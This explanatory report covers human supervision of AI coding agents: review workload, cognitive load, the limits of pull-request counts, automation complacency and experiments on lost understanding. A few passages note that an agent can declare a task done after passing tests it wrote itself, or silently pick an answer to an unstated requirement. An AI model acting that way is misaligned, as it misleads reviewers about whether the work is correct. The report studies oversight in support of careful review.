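# Supervising AI coding agents: mental load, human oversight and what output counts say about productivity

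## How coding agents change a developer's work

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, edits the files of a software project, runs commands and tests, and returns a finished change. A developer who uses one types less code and spends more of the day explaining what the change should do, waiting for it, reading it and deciding whether to accept it.

Coding agents only reached everyday use in 2025, and most developers now work with them. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 people, found that 90% of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, though it weighted the answers to avoid overrepresenting its own customers. The 90% figure may still be too high. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of 1,100 people in late April, found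 that only 59% used agents at work at all. That poll also included students, researchers and executives, but they don't explain the gap, because the figure for full-stack developers alone was also 59%. Differences in the wording of the question, the date and how each company recruited respondents could all contribute.

Using an agent every week also doesn't mean handing over all the work. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, developers estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month. Around 22% of developers put the share above 80%. Both figures are based on developers' own guesses, given in broad bands.

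Companies report that agents multiply their output, which they usually count in lines of code or in pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code). These reports don't show whether people can properly supervise this much delegated work, or whether higher counts mean more useful software.

### From request to release

Suppose someone has to add a date filter to the order list in a company's sales system so that the finance team can see one month at a time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual process for such a change on GitHub, a platform where developers store code and coordinate their work. The process begins with an issue, an entry in a shared task list where people say what they need and discuss it.

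Several decisions in this change have little to do with code, such as whether "date" means the day the customer ordered or paid, and whether a filter that ends on 31 March includes orders from that afternoon. A developer who writes the filter by hand tends to run into these questions while typing and can ask someone. An agent needs the answers in its instructions, and if they are missing, the model will often just pick something.

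A developer hands the job to GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, by assigning it the issue, much as they would to a colleague. They can add notes, such as which files to leave alone or which tests to write. GitHub warns that the agent receives the issue's title, description and existing comments when it is assigned, but nothing added to the issue afterwards. If finance comments an hour later that the filter should follow head-office time, somebody has to notice the comment and repeat it on the pull request.

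When it is time to change the code, a person first makes a branch, a separate line of the project where unfinished work cannot affect anyone else, then finds the code behind the orders page, edits it and tests it. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) running in a loop with access to tools. When an agent does this work, a surrounding program sends the model the task and scans the reply for tool requests, such as opening a file, changing it or running the tests. The program may ask the developer's permission before using sensitive tools. It then runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model.

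To add the date filter, the agent might search for the orders page, edit it until the code compiles, and edit again until the tests pass. The loop stops when the model's reply marks the task as complete, before anyone else has judged it complete. If the agent also wrote the tests, a filter that drops the last day of every month could pass them all.

A developer saves work as a commit, a reversible set of code changes with a short description. When the filter is ready, they open a pull request, which proposes merging the changes from the branch into the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request keeps the description, the changed lines, the results of automated checks and the discussion in one place. Copilot cloud agent can create the branch, write the commit messages, open the pull request and ask the developer for a review.

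In code review, someone other than the author, or an automated reviewer, reads a change, questions it, and approves it or sends it back. When an agent writes the code, it is less clear who the author is. GitHub has partly settled this by not counting the approval of the developer who requested the agent's work towards the number of approvals a project requires. Someone else must also approve the change, so a filter that took five minutes to request may need two people to check it.

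By default, GitHub does not run a project's automated checks and other workflows on the agent's changes until a person has looked at the changes and clicked a button, because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. Teams can turn this requirement off. If the reviewer spots the missing last day and comments on the pull request, the agent starts a new session and revises the code, which the reviewer then has to check again.

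Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the pull request, which adds the filter to the shared code. Finance may still not have it, because in a project that publishes numbered versions, users get the filter with the next release, a packaged version with a list of changes. People still mostly run this stage. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), with more than 30,000 respondents, 67% of developers working with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

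### Three generations of tool

Copilot cloud agent belongs to the newest of three generations of coding tool, and the older two are still in use. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, became widespread after GitHub launched the first version of Copilot in June 2022. A developer adding the date filter still decides where it goes and how it should work, starts a line, and accepts or rejects the suggested ending. They check the code a line or a block at a time, while their attention is already on that spot.

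Synchronous agents, which arrived in early 2025, work alongside the developer. For example, a developer might ask for a date filter on the orders page, then watch the agent edit several files and run the tests, approving steps or interrupting when something looks wrong. The developer spends less time typing code and more time instructing the agent and approving its work. The developer also has to wait for the agent, often too briefly to start anything else.

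Developers who use an assistant in the editor still do much of the routine work around the code by hand. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists these steps: creating the branch, writing commit messages, opening and describing the pull request, getting a review, then going back to the editor and repeating. GitHub is promoting its product here, but the list fairly describes the work that the third generation removes.

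An asynchronous agent works alone until the task is done. GitHub introduced its version in May 2025. The developer assigns the date filter, turns to other work and gets a notification when there is something to review. The developer then has to check a whole change at once, perhaps across many files, without having watched the agent make it. GitHub also lets teams start sessions on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, so nobody needs to give the instruction, and a person may first see the work at review.

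Demirer and colleagues map the three generations onto the stages of software production. In their scheme, a tool either helps the developer with a stage or produces that stage's output itself.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agent | Asynchronous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Helps the developer | Produces them, subject to review | Produces them, with or without review |
| Files | No role | Produces them, subject to review | Produces them, with or without review |
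| Commits | No role | Helps the developer | Produces them, with or without review |
| Pull requests | No role | Helps the developer | Produces them, with or without review |
| Whole projects and releases | No role | No role | No role |

The distinction between the modes in the table is less clear in practice. Claude Code and Codex, the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can run in either mode, and the same developer may watch one task closely and leave the next alone. Robbes and colleagues point out that most agents can also make commits themselves, even when a developer is working alongside them. How much the agent may do before it has to stop matters more for the developer than the mode. Developers can approve every action, set the program to accept every tool request automatically, or choose something in between.

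Few people had gone to that second extreme by spring 2026. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 69% worked with a single agent. The tools have advanced since April, so these shares may have fallen.

### Supervision and cognitive load

Supervision here means setting an agent's task, following its progress, and checking and accepting its result. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *The Work Behind Delegation*, and build on Sheridan's older account of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots. They stress that the parts depend on each other. Effort at one point changes what needs correcting later. With the date filter, a sentence in the issue about which date to use might save a round of review, while a vague issue leaves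 that decision to a pull request reviewer who may not know there is one to make.

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. To check the date filter properly, a reviewer has to keep in mind what finance asked for, how the orders page fetches its data, and how the new lines affect it. A developer who wrote the filter by hand would have learned most of this along the way, but someone reviewing an agent's work has to work it out from the finished code or approve the change without understanding it.

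It is unclear whether coding agents raise or lower a developer's total mental load. Typing, looking up function names and hunting for a missing bracket take attention, and an agent removes much of that work. But while an agent works in the background, the developer may start a second task, and then perhaps a third, and has to recall what each task was for when returning to its pull request. The developer could therefore feel less effort on each change but more over the day.

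Supervision also needs a way to fail safely. If the reviewer is tired or the tests look convincing, the easiest action is to approve the pull request. It then merges just as it would have after an hour of careful reading, and the project's count of merged pull requests goes up by one in both cases.

### What a pull-request count records

Throughput is the amount of work a developer completes in a given time, usually counted in merged pull requests. GitHub gives administrators the total number of pull requests created and merged, the number of merged pull requests that its agent created, and the median time to merge. It recommends using these figures to track how widely a company has adopted the agent and to monitor throughput.

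A merged pull request has some value as a measure because it shows that someone with the authority to accept the change did so. The change also passed the project's required checks, unlike code that an agent produced and a developer threw away.

A count of pull requests doesn't measure their size or difficulty. Correcting a misspelt label on the orders page counts as one, and so does adding a date filter. The count also doesn't show whether the finance team ever used the filter, or how long the reviewer spent on each change. Time to merge is a poor substitute for review time, because a pull request can sit untouched over a weekend and then take four minutes to read.

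Defects can increase a developer's pull request count. If a date filter drops the last day of each month and someone notices later, the fix will normally be a second pull request, whereas getting the filter right the first time would have taken only one.

The number of pull requests also depends on how developers divide the work. A developer could deliver the date filter as one pull request, or as three: one for the database query, one for the controls on the page and one for the tests. GitHub supports this with "stacked" pull requests, chains of small dependent changes that people can review and merge one by one. Small changes are easier to read, but a team that switches to this approach will see its throughput rise even if it produces no more software.

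Coding agents also encourage developers to split work into more pull requests. Copilot cloud agent opens exactly one pull request for each task, and a session cannot run longer than 59 minutes. GitHub therefore advises developers to break complex work into smaller tasks, each of which becomes its own pull request. This splitting would inflate a count of pull requests but not a count of lines of code, the other common measure. Counting lines is flawed too, because a long-winded date filter scores higher than a short one that does the same thing.

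A rise in a team's pull request count shows a rise in output if the pull requests are as large, as hard and as useful as last year's. Agents make that doubtful because they can change the mix of work. GitHub recommends assigning them straightforward issues from the backlog, including "nice to have" improvements that teams keep putting off, and work that nobody would otherwise have started. Some of those changes will be valuable, as a date filter that finance has wanted for two years may well be, but others were low priority because they had little value.

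## What developers report about supervising agents, and how their mental load is measured

Pull-request counts leave out the time developers spend planning, watching and checking an agent's work. Researchers mostly have to learn about that time by watching developers or asking them, as several groups did in 2026.

### Seven stages of supervision

Park and colleagues started from Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which has five stages. The supervisor of an autopilot or a factory robot plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result. After intervening, the supervisor either returns to teaching with revised commands or, once the job is done, uses what they learned in the next plan.

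A coding agent decides how to carry out a task, so this account might no longer fit. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers each work on their own projects for about 40 minutes, using their usual agents and thinking aloud. One fixed bugs with orders in a trading system, and another added a currency display to a game. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise. After eight sessions, the researchers built a first version of the framework from the diagrams and recordings. They compared it with each of the remaining eleven sessions, removed one stage and added one loop, and stopped when new sessions no longer changed it.

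| Stage | What the developer does | A participant's example | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success | A game developer writes down the situation, the success criteria and what to watch out for | More planning, or handing over the task |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | A frontend developer looks for obvious errors in the agent's reasoning | Wait, Review, or back to Plan if the problem is fundamental |
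| Wait | Leaves the agent running | A graduate student plans and starts another task | Monitor or Review |
| Review | Checks the finished work against what they wanted | A full-stack developer sees how many tests pass, then tries the feature by hand | Another check, Teach, Manual Fix, or acceptance |
| Teach | Sends the agent a correction | A frontend developer realises they left out a detail and supplies it | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
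| Manual Fix | Corrects the code without the agent | A backend developer makes a change by hand because it is quicker | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Saves lessons in files that guide the agent on later tasks | A product manager's company builds up shared skills and data for later plans | Plan for the next task |

Sheridan's supervisor has to translate the plan into commands before a machine such as an autopilot can use it. A coding agent can act on a detailed plan in ordinary language, so the first round of teaching becomes part of planning, and Teach now means correcting the agent. Sheridan treated checking the result as part of monitoring, but these developers saw it as separate work done after the agent had finished. They also distinguished watching an agent from leaving it alone, which is why the framework has a Wait stage. Sheridan's last stage, in which the supervisor learns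 from experience, became updating files so that the agent can use the lesson next time, even if the developer has forgotten it.

The date filter for the finance team illustrates these loops. A developer drafts a plan, asks the agent to criticise it, and settles that "date" means the day the customer paid. The agent starts work and the developer turns to something else. When the developer reviews the result, the orders from 31 March are missing. The developer can ask the agent to fix this, then wait and review again, or correct the line by hand and check again. Afterwards they might add a note to the project's instructions that date ranges include the final day.

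The framework describes short tasks better than long ones, because 40 minutes of observation can't cover a week of supervision. The researchers also showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking for a diagram. They told participants they didn't have to follow the stages, but seeing them may still have made the diagrams more like Sheridan's.

Park and colleagues also applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned reviewing and only 73 concerned monitoring. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Three demands came up at several stages. Developers had to keep the agent to what they had asked for, hold the code to a higher standard than just working, and keep understanding a codebase they were no longer writing themselves.

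Many developers planned more up front to save effort later. One wrote a "change contract" for each task, listing the files the agent could edit and what it must not touch. Others had a second agent do the checking, often one from a different company, in the hope that it would catch mistakes the first one missed. Some replaced written advice with small programs that run the relevant test after every edit, since an agent can stop following advice in a long session. Setting up and maintaining these measures is also supervision work, so it uses up part of the effort they save.

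It is unclear how well any of these habits work. Park and colleagues leave open whether more planning reduces later correction. They also picked the threads with the most passages about supervision, so their sample leans towards people who have thought hard about it.

### Lighter workloads and demanding supervision

Park and colleagues' framework describes the work but doesn't measure how hard it feels. To measure that, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Half of the respondents used agents every day, and about three quarters used at least three different agents. The researchers received 583 submissions and discarded 380, most because the respondent had finished implausibly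 fast.

The questionnaire covered how much freedom developers gave their agents, when they stepped in, how they reviewed code, and which agent actions they approved without a close look. Developers also rated how mentally demanding they found each of ten supervision activities. The researchers wrote the rating questions for this study instead of using an established scale, so the ratings are hard to compare with those from other surveys.

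Most respondents said that agents reduced their workload (83%) and the mental effort that tasks required (72%). Yet 63% rated at least five of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of the whole sample, 101 people, did so while also reporting a lighter workload. The activities that most often got these ratings were:

- reviewing and making sense of code that someone else or an agent wrote (59%)
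- keeping up with what had changed in different files, sessions or agents (58%)
- not being sure that the result was right and nothing was missing (57%)

The difficulty of tracking several sessions fits with OpenAI's limit of three to five sessions per engineer.

Both answers can be true because they measure different things. The workload question is about how working with agents compares with working without them. The ratings cover only how demanding an activity is, not how it compares with working without agents or how long it lasts. Suppose writing the date filter by hand takes three hours of fairly easy work, while checking an agent's version takes forty minutes of close reading. A developer could truthfully rate the reading as very demanding and also say that the agent had reduced their workload.

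Since 83% of respondents reported a lighter workload and 63% found at least five activities very demanding, at least 46% had to give both answers, so the overlap of one half is less surprising than it sounds. The 128 developers who found at least five activities very demanding are more informative on their own. About 79% of them reported a lighter workload, close to the 83% for the whole sample. Finding supervision hard apparently has little to do with feeling that agents have added work.

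Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They were also somewhat more likely to say that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long (0.24). Half of all respondents said they sometimes did this. The survey can't show whether being overloaded leads developers to approve more of this code, or whether approving it makes monitoring agents more stressful.

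Supervision also includes approving actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords, that may leave no trace in the pull request. Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible, so these figures are not error rates. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents.

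How closely developers supervise an agent seems to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave an agent, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing or security, explained only 2%.

Surveys like this one are good evidence of how much effort supervision takes and which parts are hard, because only the developer knows how the work feels. They are much weaker evidence of how well developers supervise. A reviewer who doesn't notice that the date filter drops the last day can't report the error, and people tend to check a machine less closely once it has usually been right. Developers' estimates of time saved are also unreliable. In one randomised trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

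### What "cognitive load" measures

Findings on mental load were already mixed before agents were common. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, attributes this partly to differences in how studies define and measure load, in the tasks they use and in participants' experience. One experiment in the review used NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate aspects of a task such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. None of its scales showed a significant difference between coding with and without ChatGPT, which then ran the now long-outdated GPT-3.5.

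"Load" can refer to more than one thing. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) separates the burden of oversight from cognitive overload. Oversight is the effort of making sure the agent's work is good enough to use, by reviewing, testing and repairing it and fitting it into the rest of the system. Overload is the strain of processing what the AI produces, including sorting through suggestions, choosing between them and asking again.

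Engineers in Gəruslu's own field research ran into the second problem when they asked for code to validate data. The AI returned long answers with alternative versions, optional settings and extra helper functions. Even if all of it was correct, they still had to decide which version suited their system. For the date filter, checking that 31 March is included would be oversight, while choosing between three designs for the calendar control would add to overload.

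The distinction is useful because the two kinds of load have different remedies. Better automated tests should reduce the work of checking the filter but won't help anyone choose a calendar. Turning off continuous suggestions would reduce the number of choices but not the amount of checking. The two overlap, though, since Gəruslu counts the mental effort of verifying code as part of oversight. Seven of the column's eight sources are blog posts and similar writing by practitioners, so it offers a way to think about load but doesn't measure it. The questionnaires researchers have used so far generally combine both kinds of load in a single rating.

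Vella and Blincoe (2026) used one such rating in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*. They surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people completed both surveys. One question asked how AI assistants affected the mental effort of development tasks, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning no change. The average across all respondents was 3.75 in the first round and 3.56 in the second, a modest benefit both times. Among the 95 who answered both, it fell from 3.74 to 3.60, which could easily be chance.

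Vella and Blincoe describe a paradox in which engineers keep reporting higher productivity while their experience of the work gets worse. Their evidence that cognitive load got worse is thin, but they have stronger evidence that the work itself changed. By the second round, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code, and the balance between creating and checking had moved significantly towards checking. They call the new part of the job "supervisory engineering work", which means directing, evaluating and correcting AI output.

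These findings mostly reflect older tools. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common in both rounds, and synchronous agents were only starting to appear by the second. The questionnaires also left out people who weren't using AI assistants, so the averages would miss anyone who had stopped using them because they were too tiring.

### Rating one task at a time

Developers gave a less favourable answer when asked about a single task. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) followed 21 developers at two California offices of SAP, a business software company, for four days in the second quarter of 2025. On a paper form, the developers recorded each task's start and end times, whether they had used generative AI, and how high their cognitive load was on a seven-point scale. They also wore a wristband that measured their pulse, skin conductance (which rises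 with sweating) and skin temperature.

Tasks done with AI scored about one point higher than tasks done without it, after the researchers allowed for the type of task, its length and differences between people. The type of task explained more of the variation in scores than AI use did. Development work scored about 0.6 points above collaborative work such as meetings, and 1.4 points above other activities. Each extra hour spent on a task added only about 0.4 points.

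Of the wristband's eleven physical measures, only variation in skin temperature improved the prediction of a developer's rating, and it explained only about 1% more of the differences between tasks. Pulse and skin conductance can distinguish easy mental tasks from hard ones in a laboratory, but at work they also respond to walking about, a warm room or an argument. A sample of 21 people is also too small to detect a small effect. For now, researchers studying mental load in an ordinary office still have to ask developers to report it themselves.

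The extra point doesn't show that AI made the tasks harder, because developers may have turned to AI for their more difficult work. Comparing tasks within a category as broad as "development" would not remove that difference. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour a day, so some people may have used it where they normally wouldn't. The form recorded AI use only as yes or no, so a quick question to ChatGPT counted the same as an hour of correcting generated code.

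Yet the same developers tended to agree, when asked in general, that working with AI took less mental effort. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that an overall judgment draws on memory, which gives more weight to recent or striking experiences, while a rating for one task stays close to the event. A simpler partial explanation may be that a task rating measures how intense the work was, while an overall judgment is closer to the total effort. Half an hour of work rated five could be less tiring than two hours rated four. This is much the same explanation as for the two answers in Wu and colleagues' survey, and both studies suggest that agents concentrate mental effort more than they remove it. Nobody has yet tested this by adding up a developer's load over whole days with and without an agent.

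### Keeping up with other people's agents

Developers also have to review changes that their colleagues' agents wrote, and public opinion on this is divided. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to help analyse a sample of blog posts and Reddit threads. Some writers called review the new bottleneck, and others said that people could stop reviewing altogether. The researchers treat these accounts as arguments rather than a record of practice, because early adopters and vendors are overrepresented and AI may have written some of the posts. They theorise that the effect of agents on review depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work.

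Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary reviewers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The paper doesn't name the company. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and Newman did the research as an intern there.

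Among respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up with the number and pace of reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Oversized pull requests had become more frequent according to 60% and less frequent according to 13%. Review left 56% feeling more mentally drained than before. Some 47% said they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often, while 19% said this happened less often. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review.

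Interviewees gave some reasons for these figures. They said developers sometimes submit code they haven't read and can't explain, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was meant to do. One developer said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they once reserved for an intern's, because a colleague's good record is little evidence of the quality of code the colleague didn't write.

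Only about 9% of the developers invited took part in the survey. Developers who were struggling with reviews may have been more likely to answer, or too busy to do so. The interviews probably overstate some problems, since the researchers mainly sought out people with the heaviest review loads. For example, interviewees complained that code authors failed to deal properly with their comments, but in the wider survey more people said this problem had become rarer (31%) than more common (24%).

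A smaller industry survey had a similar result. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. The result could help CodeRabbit sell its product, so Newman and colleagues' results deserve more weight.

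Newman and colleagues found that AI review, an obvious remedy if review is the problem, was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. This held for all four of their measures, which were whether developers had used AI for review, whether they had seen AI comments on pull requests, and how often each happened. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

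The people with the most to review have the strongest reason to try AI review, so this finding doesn't show that it fails. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. That person might report more difficulty than a colleague who gets two pull requests a week, even if the agent had halved the work. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show how much difficulty these reviewers would have had without AI. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, which left few people to compare them with.

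Of the respondents, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. These are self-reports, which can be unreliable measures of speed and quality. AI review also adds some supervision work. At least half the time, 53% found its comments too long or complex, and 28% found them difficult or slow to verify.

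Newman and colleagues conclude that AI review isn't enough by itself. The correlation adds little support for this, but more than half of the developers who could compare found it harder to keep up, even though 82% of respondents at the company had already used AI to review code. Apart from AI review, the remedies that respondents most often ranked among their top two were having code authors check their own changes before asking for a review (27%) and having them explain what each change is for (26%), both of which move work back to the author. To find out how much AI review contributes, a company would have to randomly assign some teams to use it and others to go without, then compare their review hours and the defects they miss.

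## Whether supervisors still understand the code: theory and experiments

Developers' ratings of their own effort can't show whether they understand an agent's code well enough to notice when it is wrong. Decades ago, psychologists studied a similar problem in factories, ships and control rooms, where machines did the routine work and people watched them. Their theory predicts that supervisors will check less over time and lose some of the skill they need to check well. Researchers have since tested parts of this prediction on programmers.

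### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator still has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both tasks depend on knowledge that operators used to gain by running the process by hand. An operator who hasn't done that for a year is out of practice, but has to step in just when something unusual has gone wrong.

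The first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who have skills that the next generation will have had no chance to learn. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Much of this carries over to coding. A developer who built the sales system's orders page by hand can probably guess that a date filter might drop the last day of the month. A colleague who has only ever approved an agent's changes to that page has had less chance to learn how date handling fails. The comparison is weaker for emergencies, because a code reviewer usually has time to think, can rerun the tests and can undo a merge.

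People can also trust a machine too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A developer who rewrites an agent's good filter by hand is also relying too little on automation.

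According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor a machine depends on their workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how visible its behaviour is. All three factors make an asynchronous coding agent hard to monitor well, because the developer is busy with other tasks, the agent is usually right, and nobody sees it work.

### How complacency develops

Complacency means checking a machine less than the risk of an error justifies. It can develop without anyone deciding to be careless, because reviewers find fewer faults per hour as agents improve. Suppose an agent gets 98 changes in 100 right, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each change and catches half of the faults. The reviewer would spend about 33 hours on 100 changes and find one fault. If the agent got 20 changes in 100 wrong, the reviewer would find ten in the same time.

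A reviewer who misses a fault doesn't find out, at least until a user complains, so the agent appears to get 99 changes in 100 right. Skimming the next change saves fifteen minutes and usually nothing bad happens, which makes it easier to skim the one after.

A quick review is enough if faults are rare and the worst likely outcome is a misspelt label. Quick reviews become a problem when a reviewer treats code that handles payments the same way, or keeps cutting back on checks when the effort saved is no longer worth the risk.

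Agents also increase the number of changes to check. The table compares 10 changes a week with 60, using the same invented fault rate of 2 in 100.

| Changes a week | Faulty changes a week | Faults that get through if the reviewer catches half | Faults that get through if the reviewer catches a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 a week, about 5 a year | 0.15 a week, about 8 a year |
| 60 | 1.2 | 0.6 a week, about 31 a year | 0.9 a week, about 47 a year |

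If the reviewer still catches half the faults, six times as many changes means six times as many missed faults. A company might accept that, since it also gets six times as many good changes. But at 20 minutes each, 60 reviews take 20 hours a week, up from a little over three. If the reviewer skims to keep up and catches only a quarter of the faults, the reviewer misses about 47 a year, nine times as many as at the start. To miss only the original five a year, the reviewer would have to catch about 92% of the faults.

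### What the experiments tested

The catch rate depends on the reviewer's knowledge as well as their effort, though this example only accounts for effort. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning something new. Their 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional developers, used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that counts the seconds while other functions run.

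A randomly chosen half of the participants could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts and on reading and finding errors in code that uses it.

The group that used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, about three quarters of a standard deviation, and didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was largest for finding errors and smallest for reading code, and a reviewer needs to do both. Shen and Tamkin suggest that running into errors helped people learn. The median participant without AI hit three errors and had to work out what caused them, compared with one error for the median participant with AI.

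Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had access to AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
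| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The best scores came from two people who let the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it. They took less than five minutes longer than the people who just accepted the code. But two people are far too few to base a training programme on. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been more curious or capable people who would have scored well anyway.

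The trial may overstate how much understanding developers lose on the job. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, and nobody needed Trio for their job. They also tested how well people learn an unfamiliar library, while many reviewers work in languages they have known for years. However, the result goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen did the research on a fellowship.

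*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) studied whether developers understand the code they have just finished. The paper calls this "code ownership", a term that more often refers to long-term responsibility for code. The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, and had up to 75 minutes per task. One task was to add features to the game Snake, such as a score and a leaderboard.

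After each task, an OpenAI model wrote questions about the participant's code, and the participant had up to 20 minutes to answer them with the code open but without AI. The researchers later threw out the trivial and confusing questions and graded the answers to the rest.

The median score for completing the task was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 11. Most developers would probably accept that loss to finish so much more of the task.

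Losses varied widely around the average. Undergraduates lost almost nothing, while master's students who wrote a set of tests from scratch averaged 55% correct with AI and 93% without. AI also helped most on that task, so understanding may have been lowest among the people who benefited most, but only twelve students did it. For the researchers and professionals alone, the estimated loss was similar to the whole sample's but too imprecise to rule out zero.

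Both of these experiments tested assistants, while *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent. The participants were 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week but had never used a coding agent. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot, as a chat and autocomplete assistant, and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands, in random order. Each student did the same type of task with both tools, either analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project or fixing a bug in one.

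Participants got 60% of the tasks right with the agent and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, they spent about 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25 minutes with Copilot, but tasks done with the agent took about 28 minutes in total, including the agent's working time. Participants also reported a lower cognitive load with the agent.

Participants seemed to understand the agent's work less well than Copilot's. Of the 20 participants, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, although the overall difference in ratings could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). One participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes, which fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation.

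Chen and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the code but didn't test them. Three of the four researchers also worked at All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. The two experiments that tested understanding used assistants, and the one that used an agent relied on participants' impressions. All three used AI models that are long outdated.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their assistant did, because agents require less of the developer. That seems likely if the developer just accepts the result. But an agent also frees up time, and a developer who spends it reading the code and asking about it could understand more. To find out, researchers would need to repeat Shen and Tamkin's quiz with a current agent. They should also ask participants to review a change with a planted fault, since a quiz score is only an indirect measure of whether they could catch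 one.

### Losing skills over time

These experiments took each participant a few hours at most, so they can't show whether experienced developers lose skills over the years. Research on other kinds of learning covers slightly longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) includes a trial with 120 people. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 people in total, in which AI help improved immediate results but made people do worse afterwards on their own. The harm occurred mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

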